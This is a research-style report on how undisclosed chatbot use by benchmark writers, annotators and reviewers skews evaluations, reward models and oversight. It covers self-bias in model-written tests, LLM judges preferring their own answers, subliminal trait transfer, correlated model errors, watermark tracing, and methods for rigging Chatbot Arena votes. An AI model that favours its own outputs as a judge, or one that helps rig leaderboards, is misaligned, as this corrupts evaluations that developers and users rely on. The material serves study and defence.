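If an author secretly has a chatbot write a benchmark question, the chatbot's mistakes can end up in the answer key, and a model that makes the same mistakes will earn points for them. The chatbot may also choose subjects it handles well, avoid tasks it can't do, or word the question in a way that suits related models. Rubrics written by a chatbot have the same weakness, since it will probably list the points it would have made in its own answer.

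### How much a model gains from writing the exam

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage for seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote one benchmark in mathematics and another in language understanding, and all seven then took all of them. Some benchmarks were harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average for all seven. They then compared the result with the same ratio on a benchmark that people had written:

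self-bias = (score / average score) on its own benchmark − (score / average score) on the human one

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model scores 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points.

To find the causes, the researchers changed one part of a benchmark at a time. They had each model reword human-written questions and, separately, supply the answers. They also took each model's own questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for people, reword and answer them.

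| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Measured total | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but the answer key matters most. o3-mini judged about 88% of the models' answers correct.

Suppose that models A and B both answer 88% of questions correctly, and that someone secretly used A to write 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and their answer key. If A repeats its answers, it scores 100 out of 100 on those items. B matches the key only where both models are right, which is about 77 items if their mistakes are independent. A would then score 89.2% overall and B 86.9%, although they are equally good. The real gap would be smaller, because models don't always repeat their mistakes and often share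 them with other models.

If contributors used many different chatbots, their biases would partly cancel out. When Yuan and colleagues corrected the questions and answers of each mathematics benchmark separately, self-bias fell only from 0.12 to 0.10. Mixing items from several models then reduced it to 0.02. The biases would not cancel out in this way if all the contributors preferred the same popular chatbot.

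In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that models also avoid what they do badly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in less common languages for a translation test. When the models had to supply English translations too, they wrote texts they could translate better. Gemini's error score on texts in Bemba, a Zambian language, fell from 8.5 to 2.7, but the other two models' scores fell by less than one.

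Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and marked the test. When an independent program did the marking, the models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 of a place higher on their own texts than on the others'. In a separate test with open-ended chat questions, which the models again marked themselves, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 of a place higher than the others ranked it, much the same as in Bemba.

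In two benchmarks, models had little or no advantage on their own or their company's questions. Three models wrote cases for *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis. GPT-5.1 scored 0.355 on its own cases and 0.367 and 0.360 on the others', and the differences for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 were similarly small. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests rules about software versions, found no significant advantage for any model on items from its own company. The largest gap was ten points, for GPT-4.1, but with only 60 items in one group and 120 in the other, a gap that size could arise by chance. The test could therefore easily have missed an advantage like the one reported in *Silencer*.

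SemVerBench also took its answers from two existing programs that apply the version rules rather than from a model, which removed the largest source of self-bias. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on body movement in videos, used a similar safeguard because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and was also tested on them. The developers made Gemini fill in fixed templates, derived the answers from existing annotations, and removed questions that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without seeing the video.

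Such precautions are easier when the developers know that a model wrote the items. If contributors hide this, nobody can compare a model's results on the items it wrote with its results on the rest.

### AI-written tasks at Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents carry out computer tasks by typing commands, is a documented case of contributors submitting AI-written material. In its contribution rules, *Contributing*, the project asks people to write the task descriptions and solutions themselves, because heavy use of coding assistants may make tasks artificially easy for those models. Contributors may use AI to generate other files if a person checks them. Three accepted tasks qualify a contributor for co-authorship of a research paper, which gives people a reason to work fast.

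Many contributors seem to have ignored the rule. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026), who has reviewed submissions since August 2025, calls AI-generated instructions "the most common and most obvious problem". They are wordy and over-structured, and they read as though the writer wanted the agent to succeed. Bercovich doesn't say how many submissions had such instructions, and a reviewer who relies on reading will miss the less obvious ones.

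Instructions full of hints would probably help every model, not just the one that wrote them. The measure in *Silencer* would miss much of this effect, because it compares each model with the average. The ranking might stay the same while all the scores became too high.

Bercovich accepts instructions drafted by a chatbot if a person has heavily edited them. Bercovich objects to faults that chatbots tend to introduce, such as repetition, emphasis and advice on how to solve the problem. A reviewer can point to these faults and ask for a rewrite without proving who wrote the text, so an honest contributor with a wordy style risks some extra work but not an accusation of cheating.

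For Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in 2026, people and a language model review the submissions. Agents then attempt each task, another agent tries to cheat, and a separate run tests the reference solution. The checks are meant to find faulty tasks, regardless of who wrote them. The first release had 74 tasks, so each was worth about 1.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 led with 34.4% and 33.8%, so a single faulty task could reverse their order.

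### Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data vendor Scale AI. Experts from many fields competed for shares of a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers first tried each question on leading models from several companies and kept those that the models failed (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached expert reviewers. The paper mentions no screening for AI-written text, and neither the paper nor the later revision of the exam documents a case of such text.

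The first step would still have removed many AI-written questions. If a contributor copied both the question and the answer from a model on the panel, that model would often give the same answer again, which would match the key and eliminate the question. More questions could get through if they came from a chatbot outside the panel.

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and may keep all 50 faulty ones, which would raise the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

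Expert reviewers should catch these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues estimated the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%.

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, rechecked all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repaired items had correct answers and needed fixes only to the explanation or formatting.

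Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. The checking could account for part of this rise, because the experts saw the models' answers before deciding what was correct.

Zhai and colleagues don't say who or what wrote the faulty items. Some errors, such as persuasive but subtly wrong explanations or very confident wrong ones, look like a chatbot's work, but people make them too. Terminal-Bench's *harbor index* reports a similar problem elsewhere: reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks as broken. One benchmark's automatic marker, for example, required exact phrases that the instructions never mentioned.

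### Why detectors add little here

Many benchmarks consist of short texts, mathematics and code, on which watermarks and style classifiers work worst. A question may be only a sentence or two long, and its reference answer a single number. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the results of Nemecek and colleagues imply that a test with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about 2% of watermarked code.

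The methods that worked better for annotators are also hard to use with benchmark authors. Many contribute too few items for a checker to pool. Hidden instructions have to be placed in material the writer is given, but benchmark authors usually start without any. Experts also tend to write on their own computers, where nobody records their typing.

Detectors are most likely to work on longer prose, such as the explanation of a history question or a task description of several paragraphs. But wording accounted for the smallest part of the self-bias measured in *Silencer*. Someone who rewrote a chatbot's item in their own words could get it past a style classifier while keeping the wrong answer.

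An independent answer key is probably a better safeguard, because it removes the largest source of self-bias, no matter who wrote the question. A program can sometimes calculate the answer. Otherwise, two experts can solve the problem without seeing the author's solution, though this is expensive when a question takes a specialist hours. Testing questions on several model families costs less and removes many that a model could easily answer, but the remaining questions must then be checked carefully for wrong answer keys.

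Organisers can also invite authors instead of opening the benchmark to everyone. Invited experts have a reputation to protect, and reviewers can ask them how they arrived at an answer. They can still use a chatbot, though, and a small group can cover fewer subjects. An open project can get some of the same benefits by discussing a proposal before the author writes the full task, as Terminal-Bench does.

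### Rigging the vote on public leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the same kind of formula that reward models use. Visitors are unpaid, so they have little reason to have a chatbot choose for them. But someone who wants a particular model to win could cast many votes, by hand or with a program, and the votes contain no text to check.

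Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this. But in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) could tell with very high accuracy which model had written an answer, using methods that included simple classifiers trained on word counts. They reported their findings to the Arena team in August 2024, and the team gave them a simulation platform to estimate how many votes an attacker would need.

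The stylistic habits that help a vendor catch annotators therefore also help people rig a leaderboard. Watermarks could make rigging easier, because a company could use its secret key to recognise its own model's answers. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) shows that image leaderboards have a similar weakness.

An attacker could wait for the favoured model to appear and vote for it, but this is slow. If the site pairs 100 models evenly, each appears in only 2% of comparisons, so casting 100 votes for one model would take about 5,000 comparisons. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who also voted in the other comparisons, which can change the favoured model's rank. This worked better than voting only when the favoured model appeared, and a few hundred well-placed votes could raise a model's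 rank substantially.

A few hundred votes can change a model's rank because many models are nearly level. If a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons, 300 extra wins raise its win rate to only 51.5%, but that may be enough to overtake several close rivals. The same 300 wins would raise a new model with 1,000 votes from 50% to 61.5%. Careless voters can also distort the rankings. Zhao and colleagues found that making 10% of votes malicious or low-quality could move a model by up to five places.

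Huang and colleagues also modelled the cost of an attack. A leaderboard's operators can make attacks more expensive by requiring accounts, limiting how often each account can vote and checking for automated browsers. Each measure also puts off some honest visitors, and a company with a lot of money at stake may still pay people to vote.

The site can also look for accounts that nearly always favour one company or often disagree with other voters. This could flag honest people with unusual tastes, as it could among paid annotators, and a careful attacker could avoid detection by voting honestly most of the time. But visitors don't lose pay or a job when their votes are ignored, so a leaderboard can act on much weaker evidence than a data vendor should.

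## What AI-written feedback does to reward models and human oversight

Some AI-written feedback will get past every check described so far. How much this matters depends on what the developer wanted from its annotators. If it needed labels that are right most of the time, a good chatbot may do as well as a crowd worker. But if it wanted people to catch its own model's mistakes, a judgment copied from that model is useless, even though it will usually be correct.

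### Where AI feedback has matched human feedback

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which Lee and colleagues had an off-the-shelf language model choose between summaries in place of human annotators. Training on the model's choices worked about as well as training on human ones. Lambert reports that other academic studies have also found AI preferences comparable to human ones, especially when they tested only chat. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a major technical advantage, and it is unclear which kind of data works better in which subjects.

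Even crude labels can help train a reward model. Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote simple rules for choosing between two answers, such as taking the longer one. On a large set of human preferences from Anthropic, most of these rules matched the human choice only 52–54% of the time. Adding labels from a combination of such rules still improved reward models that had little other data, though it helped less when there was more original data. A chatbot's choices match people's far more often than these rules do, so a moderate share of chatbot labels wouldn't necessarily ruin a reward model.

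Mixing human and AI labels may be better still. Miranda and colleagues found in 2024 that sending some comparisons to people and others to a model worked better than using either alone. In the research that Lambert summarises, sending the hard items to people and most of the data to a model gave the best balance on a broader set of tests. Annotators who use a model without disclosing it undermine this approach, because the developer gets AI labels on the items it had decided to pay people for. They may also be most tempted to ask a chatbot when an item is hard.

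AI can also help people judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI researchers found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. The people still made the decision themselves, and the researchers knew which model had helped them. But people may defer to the model, as in the labelling experiment in the first section, where labels moved towards the model's suggestions.

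### Why copied choices do more damage than random ones

A reward model learns a gap between the scores of two answers from the share of annotators who prefer each. Rearranging the formula from the first section gives

r_A − r_B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A, and that 30% of the annotators stop judging for themselves. The result depends on what they do instead:

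| What 30% of annotators do | Share of votes for A | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 60% | 0.41 |
| Click at random | 57% | 0.28 |
| Copy a chatbot that prefers A | 72% | 0.94 |
| Copy a chatbot that prefers B | 42% | −0.32 |

Random clicks shrink the gap but leave A ahead, whereas choices copied from a chatbot can more than double the gap or reverse it. Over thousands of comparisons, random clicks tend to cancel out, while a chatbot's consistent bias, such as one toward long answers, pushes the reward model the same way each time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to match that bias.

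In the third row, uniform feedback also hides disagreement. Two in five people preferred B, but in the data little more than a quarter appear to. Crowd workers' summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific also became more alike when ChatGPT wrote them. A developer who collects several opinions to find out where people differ would underestimate how much they differ.

### Models that prefer their own answers

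One well-known bias is self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could recognise their own news summaries, and that this ability was correlated with preferring them.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, repeated the test with newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the sources of the answers hidden. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it.

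All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names did not reduce it: on a sample of 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them showing. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was between 0.5 and 0.6 places.

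Scores can hide a model's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other models scored them, yet ranked them above 94% of their competitors. It was a strict marker, so a developer who looked only for generous scores would have missed the bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. A model that has answered a question badly is often uncertain which answer is better, and may pick a bad one regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Judges voted for those answers nearly as often. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.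 In one test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39% chance of being better, but only about 7 points of that were due to the answers being its own.

Uncertainty can't explain all of Ansari and colleagues' result, though. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own 4.5th on average, so it would overrate its answers if they were weak and underrate them if they were strong. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the two best average ranks, both placed their own answers higher than the other models did. Doctors had not finished their own review of the answers, so some of these judgements may have been right.

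In training, a judge that favours its own answers adds a consistent bias, whereas an unsure judge mostly adds noise. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much self-preference occurs because the judge's own answers are better, and that harmful self-preference persists mainly on tasks the judge does badly. In that study, long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful kind, although Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning helps.

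Self-preference gives neither answer an obvious advantage when both come from the same model. It matters more in datasets that compare many models' answers, such as NVIDIA's, because an annotator who secretly asked ChatGPT to choose could systematically favour OpenAI's models.

### What a model learns from another model's text

The bias can also pass to a new model through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between these students. A judge might favour its own student because the student had picked up its habits. The researchers measured this as

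leakage = (win rate with its own teacher judging − average win rate) / average win rate

The leakage score measures how far a student model's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers' verdicts, as a percentage of that average. A pair's score is the mean of the two students' results. Leakage averaged 23.6% between Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If two students were equally good, this score would mean that each won about 62% of the contests its own teacher judged and 38% of those the other teacher judged. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage.

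Leakage was much smaller when the students learned from the teachers' preferences between existing answers instead of from answers the teachers wrote. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, it was 5.2%, or roughly 53% of contests against 47%. This comparison used only one pair of teachers, but it suggests that students pick up more of a chatbot's habits from its answers than from its preferences.

Leakage rose with the share of AI-written data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The judges were also poor at identifying their student models' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest wouldn't help. Human evaluation should avoid this bias, but only if the evaluators don't use the same chatbot to do their work.

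Some traits can pass on through text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and separators.
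3. They trained a student model on the rest, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it said "cat" more often than before.

A reviewer who read every line of that data would find nothing wrong with it. But the effect depends heavily on the teacher and student models being related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between the base models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For example, when an OLMo teacher liked dogs, its Qwen student named them 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

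Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the standard instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, the chance that Qwen named the wolf rose from 9% to 50% with the instructions used in training, but only to 13% without any instructions.

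Later studies have nevertheless found the effect elsewhere. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it in Pythia-160M, a small model not trained as an assistant. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that handle images, which chose one target animal 40.4% of the time, up from 30.5%. The strength of the effect varied with the trait and the model.

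The riskiest case for annotation would be someone using a developer's released chatbot to write feedback for its successor, since the two may share a base model. Contractors who use ChatGPT on OpenAI projects could be doing this. The successor might then inherit quirks that OpenAI was trying to remove, even if the feedback never mentioned them. But none of these experiments used realistic feedback mixed with human data, so the size of this risk is unknown.

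### Will the data collapse?

A more dramatic worry is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). As Lambert summarises it, a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses rare facts and styles, and its small mistakes grow with each round.

Chance alone can eliminate a writing style when models are trained on other models' text. Suppose 5% of people write in some unusual style. A developer trains a model on 100 human texts, has it write 100 new ones, trains the next model only on those, and keeps going. Even if each model learns the proportion of each style perfectly, the proportions drift a little every round because each set of 100 texts is a random sample. If one round contains no text in the unusual style, no later model can learn it. In the long run, the style disappears 95% of the time and becomes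 the only style the other 5%.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers needn't throw away the earlier data. If the developer in the example keeps all the old texts and adds 100 new ones each round, each round changes the overall mix less than the one before. The typical error in the unusual style's share then stays below about 2.8 percentage points however many rounds follow, compared with about 2.2 points for the original 100 human texts alone. Lambert concludes that human data, varied teachers and good filters largely prevent collapse.

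Undisclosed model use is therefore unlikely to cause a collapse on its own, since much of the data still comes from people. But it weakens the usual remedy, which is to use human data to keep a model's output varied, because developers may have less of that data than they think. Human text from before late 2022 is safer to rely on, though it can't include people's opinions of current models.

### A second opinion from the same source

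The strongest reason to care about undisclosed model use is that people often give feedback as a check on a model, and a reviewer can catch an error only if they don't make the same one.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong. Reviewers who work independently catch 70% of these errors, so 30 remain, or 3% of the items. If 30% of the reviews instead repeat the model's own verdict, they miss all 30 of the errors they cover. The independent reviews miss 21 of the other 70, so 51 errors remain, or 5.1% of the items.

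The usual quality measures could improve at the same time. Suppose that honest reviewers also wrongly reject 10% of the correct answers, while copied reviews accept everything:

| | All reviews independent | 30% copied from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that are correct | 88% | 88.6% |
| Reviews that agree with the model | 84% | 88.8% |
| Items with an error nobody caught | 3% | 5.1% |

In this example, the copied reviews are individually more accurate than the honest ones, at 90% against 88%. A vendor that paid bonuses for accuracy or agreement would reward the people who had stopped checking. Evidence that chatbots label as well as crowd workers therefore doesn't show that copied reviews are an adequate check, because it measures average accuracy across all items, and a check has to work on the items the model got wrong.

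A second reviewer helps less when reviewers sometimes copy. If two independent reviewers check every item, 0.9% of the items still contain an error, but that share rises to 2.6% if each reviewer copies 30% of the time.

If an annotator uses a different model from the one under review, the outcome depends on how many of the reviewed model's errors the other model catches. If it catches 40%, about 3.9% of the items keep an error. If it catches 85%, about 2.6% do, fewer than if honest people did all the reviews. Secretly using a very good and very different model could improve the check, but the developer couldn't know this or plan around it.

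However, different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. People would probably choose some of the same wrong answers, so not all of the difference is specific to AI. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

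Kim and colleagues also found that when they used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models got inflated scores for sharing its mistakes, and more accurate ones got scores that were too low. A developer testing its best model this way could underestimate that model.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias with nine judges and 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. In a separate experiment, strong models trained on weaker models' labels improved more when the two made different mistakes. Labels copied from a model similar to the one being trained are therefore less useful for training it.

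Using several chatbots adds less independence than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Other studies usually find 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n judges are equally good and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

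n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models would never bring the total above 1.3, but enough people would approach five.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern in marking, which is closer to rating answers than forecasting is. AI judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, and even judges from different vendors made overlapping errors. The human markers may have followed unwritten conventions, so some of the AI judges' errors may not reflect poor judgement.

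### Looking for traces in a trained model

If filtering misses watermarked text, the watermark may still reveal it after training. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark's pattern. They call such text radioactive, and mention crowd workers' use of ChatGPT as one way it could enter a dataset by accident.

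In their main experiment, a Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. The researchers trained an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the text carried the mark. Running the ordinary detector on the trained model's output didn't work well, because the remaining signal was too weak. They used a more sensitive test:

1. Feed the trained model watermarked text similar to what it may have learned from.
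2. At each position, record which token the model considers most likely to come next.
3. Use the secret key to check whether the green list contains that token.
4. Count each sequence of tokens only once, and see whether green tokens come up more often than chance would allow.

This requires access to the model's weights. Without it, the tester has to prompt the model and score its answers, which took about 10,000 queries in the experiment. Step 4 is essential because a model may repeat a marked phrase that is already in its context. When the researchers skipped it, the test gave a confident false positive for a model that had never been trained on watermarked text.

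How much watermarked text the test can detect depends on what the tester has:

| Tester's access | Share of watermarked text detected | Chance of so strong a result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the training texts | 1% | Below 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Answers only, and the training texts | 1% | Below 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| Weights only | 5% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Answers only | 10% | Below 1 in 100,000 |

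The strength of the trace also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. The trace was very strong with one token but much weaker with four, the number SynthID-Text uses. A longer sequence is less likely to recur, so the model has less chance to memorise what follows it. In a fairly short test on a model trained entirely on watermarked text, the four-token version gave only weak evidence, with a typical p-value of about 0.04. Training that fits the data more closely leaves a stronger trace, and further training on human text weakens it without removing it. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses the same kind of trace to test whether a model has trained on a benchmark's watermarked questions.

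Meta's later tests of TextSeal gave more encouraging results for current watermarks. Sander and colleagues had a model write solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a smaller model on about 2,000 to 2,400 of those solutions. TextSeal, Aaronson's method and SynthID-Text all left a clear trace in the smaller model, even though mathematics gives a model little choice of words. But the testers had the weights and the training texts, every solution was watermarked, and each watermark depended on three preceding tokens instead of four.

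A developer that still has the annotators' texts and the right key can test the texts directly, without testing the model. Testing the model for traces of a watermark is more useful when the texts are no longer available, or when the developer would rather not show them to the company that holds the key. Anthropic, for instance, could test a rival's model for traces of Claude's watermark without seeing the rival's training data.

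Such an audit is difficult when only some AI-written text is watermarked. If 30% of the submissions are AI-written and a third of those carry a watermark, 10% of the data is marked. That would be just enough for a test that uses only the model's answers, provided all the marks came from one company. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each marked a third of the watermarked text, each company's key would match only about 3% of the data, which is below the level that Sander and colleagues detected without the training texts, even with access to the model's weights.

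A positive result could also have causes other than annotators using chatbots. Developers openly train on model-written demonstrations, and the web pages used in early training now contain watermarked text. To attribute the result to annotators, an auditor would have to compare the model before and after it learned from their work and rule out other sources. Even then, the test wouldn't identify which annotators had used a chatbot or which records to remove.

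An audit of this kind can't find copied clicks, but the developer can measure whether its reviewers still catch errors. It could collect 100 mistakes that its model made and failed to notice, confirm them with trusted experts, and mix them into the normal work. In the earlier example, independent reviewers would catch about 70 of them, and a group that copied 30% of its verdicts from the model would catch about 49. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A low result could also mean that the reviewers were tired or unqualified, but in each case they would be missing errors that the developer was paying them to find.
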